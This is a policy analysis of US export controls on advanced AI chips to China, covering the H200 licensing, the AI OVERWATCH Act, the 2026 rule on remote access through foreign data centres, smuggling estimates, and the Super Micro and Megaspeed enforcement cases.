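None of the approved chips had shipped by that date. Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Financial Express reports that several major internet companies had nevertheless obtained about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the average price would have been at most $4,000, far below any plausible price for an H200. Most of the chips in Hong Kong therefore can't have been part of those sales.

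On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors the company had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China. She gave no reason. Congress was examining Nvidia's compliance with export rules at the time, and an analyst quoted by CBS News thought the company was trying to reassure regulators. Beijing's resistance is another possible explanation. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

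The policy of conditional sale depended on China accepting American chips on American terms. The administration argued that such sales would strengthen the US technology industry, and Nvidia argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Individual Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government was willing to give up much of the supply to protect its own industry, so a US licence was not enough to complete a sale.

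### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The confusion over the headquarters test came from how the AI Diffusion Rule was drafted. The test began as a separate rule on end users, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part that covers upper-tier chips into the same section as its new worldwide licence requirement. When the bureau declined to enforce the new requirement, exporters could not tell whether it had suspended the test too.

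The test predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's promise not to enforce *new* requirements did not cover it. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the test still applied.

This reading implies that exporters broke the law if they sent upper-tier chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries without a licence during the previous year, unless an exception applied. Exporters can reply that the bureau created the confusion. Crowell & Moring call the position before the guidance ambiguous, but also advise companies to consider reporting possible past violations. The bureau has the stronger case on the text, because it had suspended only new requirements. Its year of silence still matters, especially in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove that an exporter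 broke the law wilfully. Commerce can impose a civil penalty without proving intent.

The guidance gave exporters no amnesty, but it allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice", provided they otherwise complied with the export rules. Operators could therefore avoid an immediate shutdown, though without knowing how long the permission would last.

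### Congress and the AI Overwatch Act

Commerce can reverse its review policy with a new regulation, as it did for the H200. Members of Congress from both parties have tried to limit that power. Their first major attempt was the GAIN AI Act, from senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, which would have required companies to give American customers first claim on advanced chips before selling them to China. It passed the Senate in October 2025, but negotiators removed it from the annual defence bill amid White House opposition, as reported in Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). According to Banks, the H200 rule adopted the bill's core principles, and the rule's supply certification does resemble them.

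The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a U.S. House bill that Republican committee chairman Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, goes further. Commerce would have to send Congress each proposed licence for China and five other countries at least 30 days before approving it. The submission would name the buyer, give the number of chips, and explain how Commerce would keep the chips from supporting the buyer's military or intelligence services. Commerce would also have to certify that American buyers had enough chips and high-bandwidth memory. The H200 rule does not cover memory. Congress could block the licence during those 30 days by enacting a joint resolution.

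The bill would give Congress less power than its opponents claimed. They thought it took too much power from the president. The activist Laura Loomer complained that it "hands veto power to Congress", and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a similar criticism. But a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, and Congress would have to finish the process within the 30 days. Congress has never stopped an arms sale through the similar procedure on which Mast modelled his bill. In practice, the bill would probably delay licences and expose them to scrutiny. The records of H200 approvals did not become public until months after Commerce had granted them.

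The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks introduced in April, keeps the 30-day wait and extends the notice period to 60 days for applications sent during the summer. But its section on licence reviews drops the joint resolution. It also creates a stricter category for chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, and for data-centre chips first sold after 1 January 2026 that exceed the 2023 limits. Like the H200 rule, this would discourage companies from designing new chips just below the limits.

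Both bills, as introduced, would cancel existing licences for China. The Commerce Department would then have to refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration sends Congress a national strategy on AI and chips.

In July Banks got his bill included in the Senate's version of the defence bill. His bill's main provisions would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months and require Commerce to certify that exports of weaker chips would not reduce American supply (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House's defence bill had no comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied to keep the restrictions out of the final version, arguing that broad limits would encourage China to develop its own chips faster.

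The companies appear to have lost. The reporter Maggie Eastland wrote on 4 December 2026, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved the measure the day before and was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and its final text was not yet public.

It was unclear how long the ban on chips of the B200's generation would last. Eastland reported at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues described a revised draft that would make the ban permanent. It was also unclear whether the final bill would include the House's power to block individual licences. Even a temporary ban written into law would prevent the president from offering those chips to China in a trade negotiation without first going back to Congress.

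## Controlling rented computing power

A ban on shipping chips to China does not stop Chinese companies from renting them in other countries. In January 2009 the US Commerce Department's export bureau advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The bureau confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

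The gap began to matter after October 2022. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026). Data centres there bought the chips legally and rented them to Chinese customers. Smugglers probably moved some of the chips to China, and import figures don't distinguish those chips from the ones that were rented out. But a company that can rent chips legally has less reason to smuggle them.

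The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad before new restrictions arrived.

Nvidia lobbied against limits on renting, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. One argument against such limits is that a rented chip stays outside China and its owner can cut the customer off, which nobody can do once the chip is in China. But cutting off a customer doesn't undo the training it has already done, because the customer can copy the finished model's weights to China.

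### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and tell the government when a foreign customer could use the computing power it ordered to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Commerce based the proposal on emergency powers against foreign hacking rather than export law, and had not made it final when the Biden administration left office a year later. The rule would not have covered a Malaysian-owned data centre that bought its own chips and did not resell another company's service.

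Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have barred cloud companies with trusted status from training the most advanced models for customers based outside a list of close partner countries, unless the bureau gave permission. It never enforced this condition either.

When the bureau abandoned that rule in May 2025, it published a weaker policy statement, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises. If a rental company trained models for firms headquartered in China, exporters were to treat this as a "red flag", a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters must resolve a red flag before going ahead. Ordinary commercial renting could continue.

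The Remote Access Security Act would change the law to bring remote access under Commerce's control. The House passed one version in September 2024, which died in the Senate, and another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The Senate had not passed the second version by early December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

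### The limit on foreign data centres

The administration went ahead without the bill. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final rule", which lets an agency act first and take comments afterwards. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. The rule aims to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

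The central provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, concerns computing power provided to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or the 21 other countries in Country Group D:5. It requires a licence to send a controlled chip or server to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to such companies. Officials review applications case by case.

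Nvidia sells its current chips in racks of 72. National Law Review calculates that the limit allows four racks of B200s or three of the newer B300s.

In export law, knowledge of a prohibited use includes awareness that one is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. The supplier must obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to show them to the bureau. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

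Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone based in the listed countries. The bureau wanted to stop companies from evading the controls "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the requirement as broader than the headquarters test, because a Chinese investor might control a company without being its parent.

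Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's capacity across several buildings. The bureau adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that operate as one, even if they are connected only digitally. A Chinese company can't safely use a middleman either. If a Thai firm rents chips to train a model for a company in Beijing, the capacity counts as provided for the Beijing company.

The control also applies after a chip is delivered. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original import. A supplier that ships without a licence must therefore warn the buyer that such a change would need US permission. The control still applies to chips built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's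 value.

If the exporter files a report with the bureau, an exemption lets a data centre provide any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The exemption spares the everyday operations of companies like ByteDance, but it will be hard to enforce, because a chip that ranks videos during the day can help train a language model at night, and the data centre's operator may not be able to tell from outside what its customer is running.

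Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This provision applies to anyone who provides a "significant volume" of computing power, a term the rule does not define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means more than 12 million TPP.

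Two gaps remain. A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States, because those chips never leave the country. It could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, which would work poorly for training one large model but could work well for serving a finished model to customers.

### A licence for every shipment to five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement depends only on the destination, so a Malaysian hospital that wants controlled chips for its own research needs a licensed supplier even if it has no connection to China.

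The bureau chose these countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and it can add others. It reviews applications case by case, considering how well the country runs its own export controls and how far it cooperates with US investigators. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that Commerce may also impose import restrictions or new licence rules in response to governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister had already said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

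Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report listing the companies involved and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity, the destination and the date. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Johor while a Malaysian competitor there waits for a licence. Presumably, American companies are exempt because US officials can inspect and punish them more easily, but a company's nationality is a crude guide to how carefully it checks its customers.

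The exemption doesn't extend to the limit on data centres. An American company in Singapore that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers needs a licence too. WilmerHale confirms that the rule as issued doesn't exempt US-operated data centres that block users in embargoed countries, although The Information, a technology news site, had reported before publication that it would.

Elsewhere the rule replaces the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement with the narrower one that came before it, which covers China, Russia, most of the Middle East and some other countries. Officials now review licence applications for many of these destinations, including the United Arab Emirates, with a presumption of approval.

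### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

A Chinese company that could not buy or rent enough Nvidia chips could still design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. US rules already required factories to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. The November rule removes two of the ways to show that a chip is not controlled when the designer or its parent company is in China, one of the five newly controlled countries or certain others. The factory must now generally deal with a designer that the bureau has approved or authorised.

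The rule also requires a licence before a factory or packaging company hands over a data-centre chip for a designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorised", wherever the chip is going. This affects companies that have nothing to do with China. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorised" and face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them individually.

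### A Malaysian operator with 4,000 H100s

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company runs one data centre with 4,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a firm with a Chinese parent. Those 800 chips add up to about 12.7 million TPP, roughly 5.5% over the limit.

If the lease began before the rule appeared, the operator has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut the lease to 757 chips (11.98 million TPP). If the lease has not yet begun, the 90-day period does not apply, and the operator needs a licence before it gives the firm access to more than 757 chips.

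The operator also has to check who owns its other customers, because the limit appears to apply to all customers from the listed countries combined. If it cuts the lease to 700 chips but rents another 100 to a Malaysian start-up that is training a model for a company in Shenzhen, its total is back at 800 and it needs a licence again.

The supplier's obligations depend on when it ships the chips. The new section doesn't apply to chips delivered before 19 November 2026, and the Chinese-owned firm rents far less than half the data centre, so the supplier probably has nothing to disclose about those chips. That would change if the firm had been the real purchaser.

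The next shipment to the data centre needs a licence both because the destination is Malaysia and because the data centre is over the limit. The supplier must obtain the operator's customer records before shipping. The shipment needs the licence even if all the new chips are for Malaysian customers, because the limit applies to the computing power the data centre provides to Chinese companies, whichever chips provide it.

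Small changes to the facts give different results:

| Situation | Licence under the data-centre limit? | Licence for new chips because of the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 chips rented to the Chinese-owned firm | Yes | Yes |
| 757 chips | No | Yes |
| 800 chips, only for product recommendations, with a report filed | No | Yes |
| 800 chips, but the operator has an American parent | Yes | No, if the supplier reports monthly |
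| 2,400 chips | Yes, and in the bureau's view an older control applies too | Yes |
| 800 chips in a data centre in Texas | No | No |

### Whether the bureau can regulate renting

Critics doubt that the bureau's power over exports and transfers extends to a foreign company's rental service. The bureau answers that it is regulating the chip. A controlled chip stays under US rules after delivery, and a change in its use within a foreign country counts as a transfer under those rules. On this view, an operator that takes on a large Chinese customer is using a controlled chip in a prohibited way, much as if it lent the chip to a weapons laboratory. The bureau calls the new section "a logical extension of existing controls".

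WilmerHale sees an attempt to regulate the service itself, including services that non-American companies provide. The firm also takes the bureau's support for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that the bureau believed it needed a change in the law. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they already claim, so this support isn't an admission, but it would be awkward to explain in court. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

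A court may not consider the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau's decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency. A constitutional challenge is still possible, but the question is more likely to reach a court if a company contests a penalty.

The bureau's argument works best for new shipments, because a chip crosses a border and the bureau is only adding a condition to the sale. It is weakest for leases already running, where no chip moves and the use doesn't change. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. The only stated consequence of not having the licence is future export restrictions. An operator that depends on buying the next generation of Nvidia chips will take that threat seriously even if its lawyers think the bureau has exceeded its authority.

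### Whether large leases were already illegal

The bureau also says it had already restricted some renting since 2023. The headquarters test covers chips sent "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. According to the introduction to the November rule, this "is not, and has never been limited" to chips that such a company receives itself. In the bureau's view, the test also covers chips that the company bought indirectly, and chips in a data centre where the company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. The bureau advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

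The wording gives the bureau some support. "For" is broader than "to", and if an operator fills a hall with chips to serve a single Chinese tenant, it is natural to say it bought them for that tenant. The 2009 advice was about selling computing capacity in general and didn't cover buying hardware on behalf of one customer.

Still, it is hard to see how companies could have known. National Law Review stresses that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and Wiley Rein conclude that US controls did not bar such access before November 2026. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. The phrase "for an entity" does not suggest a 50% test. In a May 2025 statement, the bureau told exporters to treat training for Chinese companies on rented chips as a warning sign of military use, but did not indicate that a large lease might itself be illegal,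 which fits poorly with its current position. The bureau could reply that the statement covered leases of every size, most of them for less than half of a data centre.

Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, judges should not defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation if that reading would unfairly surprise the people it binds. The bureau will therefore find it harder to punish leases from before November 2026 than to enforce the new limit. An operator whose main tenant was Chinese must decide whether to rely on that decision or report itself. Reporting itself would normally reduce any penalty, but it would also give the bureau evidence of conduct that a court might later find legal.

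## Investigating and punishing diversion

Diversion happens when a legally bought chip ends up with a buyer or in a country for which a US licence was required but not obtained. Investigators rarely see this happen, so they usually have to work out months later where a company's chips went, and then decide whether the evidence supports a fine, a place on the Entity List or a criminal charge.

### How a case runs

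The first warning sign is often a buyer whose orders don't fit its business. Hao Global, a company near Houston, had almost no assets but received more than $50 million in transfers linked to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). In 2024 the Commerce Department's monitoring for diversion led it to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Commerce and the Justice Department described what followed in a joint statement of 16 November 2026, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises.

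Investigators began with the seller, asking Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and other partners. Nvidia's records may therefore show only the first buyer, so investigators have to follow the chips from company to company. A seller can also act on its own suspicions. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the government blacklisted the company.

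That same month, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Singaporean police officers went with them, because US agents have no police powers abroad and need the host government's consent. An on-site check shows only what is in a building on the day of the visit. Singapore has also brought its own charges, accusing three men in February 2025 of lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025) reports that the two governments shared information to find out whether US controls covered those servers.

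The bureau can then impose a civil penalty, which under the Export Control Reform Act can reach twice the value of the transaction. If the evidence suggests a wilful violation, the bureau can bring in the Justice Department. The Commerce and Justice departments have run a joint strike force on sensitive technology since February 2023. By late 2024 it had charged 34 defendants in 24 cases involving Russia, China and Iran. Most of these cases did not involve AI chips.

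Blacklisting a company requires less evidence than prosecuting it. The government needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company to the blacklist by majority vote, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rule that puts the decision into effect.

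### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from press reports and court cases. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, estimated that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year if they tried. Its 2025 study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

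The CNAS researchers multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sold. Both figures are very uncertain. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, some offering a few dozen chips and others taking orders for thousands.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined that method with a second one. For the second, the researchers listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then increased it for undetected smuggling. They ran both calculations thousands of times with different assumptions. The allegations method gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and the market method gave about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

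The table gives these estimates in H100 equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk, using the CNAS figure for 2024: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

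The number of physical chips is smaller, about 466,000 by Epoch AI's median estimate, because a B200 counts as more than one H100. None of the figures include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS model of the grey market for one of its methods. Epoch AI's other method depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for almost 90% of the computing power in its list of allegations. It also depends on a guess that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. The researchers based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The evidence shows that smuggling is large, but not whether enforcement is improving.

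### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to unlawfully divert servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The account below comes from the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* and remains an allegation, except for what Sun has admitted.

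Prosecutors say the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer, which had them repackaged and shipped to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly gave Super Micro's compliance staff false documents to get the orders approved.

The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, and the indictment alleges that most of the servers it ordered ended up in China. The department put a figure on diversion only for the period between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China, so the total is probably well above that. News reports often give the buyer's entire spending as the value of the smuggled goods.

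The defendants also allegedly tried to deceive two sets of inspectors. For Super Micro's audit of the buyer in August 2025, they set out non-working replicas of the servers in a warehouse. They later reused some of the replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say they staged thousands of replicas in all. Inspectors who count machines without testing them could mistake such replicas for the real servers.

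Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A judge will sentence him in September 2027, nearly four years after the scheme began. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026. In early December he still denied the charges. Chang is a fugitive. Press reports have named Alibaba as a recipient of the servers, which the company denies.

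Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says it knew nothing of the scheme and has cut ties with all three men. The allegation that the men set out to deceive its compliance staff supports that defence. Shareholders have nevertheless sued the company, accusing it of hiding how much it depended on illegal sales to China. Fortune (2026) notes that Super Micro had broken export rules before, pleading guilty in 2006 over computer parts that reached Iran and paying a criminal fine of $150,000.

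### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Nvidia told the US government that it had inspected the company's data centres and found the Nvidia hardware where it should be. Bloomberg then compared trade records with Nvidia's inventory. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had accounted for only about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses but wouldn't say how many chips were there, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 reached China.

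The "no sell" listing doesn't seem to have stopped the supply. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The processors may have come from earlier orders or through another supplier.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It says inspections by the US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, and that Singapore closed its investigation in 2026 without taking action against it. Megaspeed served Chinese customers such as Alibaba from its data centres, but renting out computing power was generally legal at the time.

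On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for any licence. One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called Apex's inclusion a mistake.

Observers disagree about how much the listing will achieve. Commerce left out a designation, known as Footnote 4, that extends US controls to more goods made abroad. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that without it the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that the foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for chips like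 the H200 and B200, but the omission could still let Megaspeed buy weaker foreign-made chips.

### Charges and convictions

The two departments said in their joint statement that they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Two people charged in chip cases, Sun and the owner of Hao Global, have pleaded guilty.

| Case | Legal position in early December 2026 |
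|---|---|
| Hao Global | Convicted: the company's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro | Sun convicted on a guilty plea; Liaw charged and denies it; Chang charged and a fugitive; company not charged |
| Megaspeed | Under criminal investigation and on the Entity List; nobody charged |

Commerce also claimed an eighteenfold increase in fines over the Biden administration, which is hard to interpret. The bureau fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, under Biden, so an eighteenfold rise in total fines would require more than $5.4 billion. The figure also covers all export controls, not just those on AI chips. One of the largest recent penalties, about $252 million, was for sending chipmaking equipment to China.

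### Staff, money and the gap in blacklisting

Congress gave the bureau $191 million for 2025 and $235 million for 2026 to cover licensing and enforcement for every controlled product. The servers in the Super Micro case cost more than ten times either amount.

The bureau has also lost expertise. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled staff had left in 18 months, including its main expert on chips, and federal records show that the senior career post in export enforcement is vacant (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). In August 2025 Reuters reported that the bureau was nearly paralysed and had its longest licensing backlog in more than 30 years (Malay Mail, *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say*, 2025). Commerce replied that it would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raised serious security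 questions, which could explain the slow licensing but not the departures.

Before the Megaspeed listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security had gone about 13 and a half months without adding to the Entity List, its longest gap since 2008. CBS News later reported that Commerce had gone 18 months without blacklisting a company, but the bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 26 companies and three addresses on 8 October 2025. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculate that the bureau made additions every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, it would have made 11 rounds of additions during the gap.

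A list soon becomes less useful if the bureau stops adding to it, because smugglers can set up new companies under new names. Koren and Spicher cite a firm that the bureau listed in 2019 for trying to buy electronics for Iranian weapons. The firm changed its name twice, and the bureau had to update the listing each time.

The gap began just before the United States and China agreed a trade truce at the end of October 2025. Commerce then paused export-control actions affecting China, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding back listings for more than 100 companies. Much of the gap may therefore reflect a White House decision to protect the truce, rather than a lack of staff or a favour to Nvidia.

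### The claims that cases stalled inside Commerce

In December 2026, four unnamed people familiar with the bureau's enforcement work told CBS News that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, had regularly obstructed investigations of companies suspected of selling Nvidia chips to China. One said officials cut back 50 or 60 investigations after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. CBS News reported in *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* that investigators grew so frustrated that they began passing cases to the FBI, and that one of these cases became the Super Micro prosecution. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations that Lutnick interfered "completely false".

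Bloomberg had already reported restrictions on the Megaspeed investigation. In the late summer of 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler to ask whether the bureau had played any part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. In the following weeks, bureau staff had to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, and they were told not to mention Megaspeed in communications outside the bureau. Teter also contacted investigators directly, and when they forwarded his email, Kessler told them to handle the case by the book. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* carried this account and the bureau's reply that it follows the rules in every case and that enforcement is "at an all-time high".

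These contacts drew more suspicion in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang. Nvidia says Teter didn't know about it when he called Kessler. US officials also suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion.

In late 2025 the Justice Department asked the bureau to pause its work on Megaspeed. Prosecutors often do this to keep a civil case from disrupting a criminal one, so the pause alone doesn't suggest interference. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy* notes that the *New York Times* investigation didn't establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the pause. But a criminal investigation doesn't explain why the bureau treated requests to Nvidia differently from requests to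 other companies.

The dispute also reached the cabinet. Axios reported that President Trump had approved action against suspected diverters three times in 2026 and that Lutnick had delayed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that other departments had supported enforcement but that "Commerce has the pen". His complaint is stronger evidence of delay than the anonymous accounts, because he made it under his own name about a colleague, but it doesn't establish a motive. The anonymous accounts may also share sources, so several articles making the same claim aren't necessarily independent confirmation. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence and could obtain internal emails that would help settle the question.

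### What it takes to deter a smuggler

A smuggler who cares only about money will compare the profit from a sale with the expected fine. Suppose the profit is 30% of the sale's value and the fine is twice its value. If investigators catch a share *p* of sales, the average fine per sale is 2*p* times the sale's value. Fines alone deter smuggling only if:

2*p* > 0.30, so *p* > 15%

This assumes that a smuggler who gets caught keeps the profit. Seizure lowers the threshold, because the smuggler also loses the money spent on the chips, which is 70% of the sale's value here.

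| What happens when investigators catch a sale | Share they must catch to deter it |
|---|---|
| The smuggler pays the fine but keeps the profit | 15% |
| The smuggler pays the fine and loses the profit | 13% |
| Officials seize the chips before the buyer pays, with no fine | 30% |
| Officials seize the chips and the smuggler pays the fine | 10% |

Seizure also keeps the chips out of China, which a fine imposed years later can't do. In the Hao Global case, prosecutors said they had seized chips worth millions of dollars and stopped about $100 million more from leaving the country.

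A 30% profit may be an underestimate. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's price. If a smuggler buys a server for $100,000 and sells it for $150,000, the profit is $50,000. A fine of twice the purchase price is $200,000, so investigators would have to catch 25% of sales for the expected fine to equal the profit. At a resale price of $200,000, they would have to catch half. Transport, bribes and payments to other middlemen reduce the profit, so these thresholds are upper limits.

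Epoch AI's central guess of a 25% detection rate includes cases that journalists report, even if nobody is punished. If only half of detected sales led to the maximum fine, the effective rate would be 12.5%. That is below the 15% threshold, so fines alone would not deter a smuggler with a 30% profit.

Smugglers are more likely to be caught the more shipments they send. If each shipment has a 5% chance of discovery, a smuggler who sends ten has a 40% chance of being caught at least once, and the investigation may then expose the earlier shipments.

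Many smugglers also can't pay large penalties. A penalty of twice $2.5 billion would be $5 billion, far more than most brokers have, and a shell company can close before the bureau demands payment. Prison matters most for these people because they can't pass a sentence on to shareholders or a bankrupt company. Conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison. The threat of prison also gives defendants a reason to cooperate with prosecutors, who can use their evidence against the organisers.

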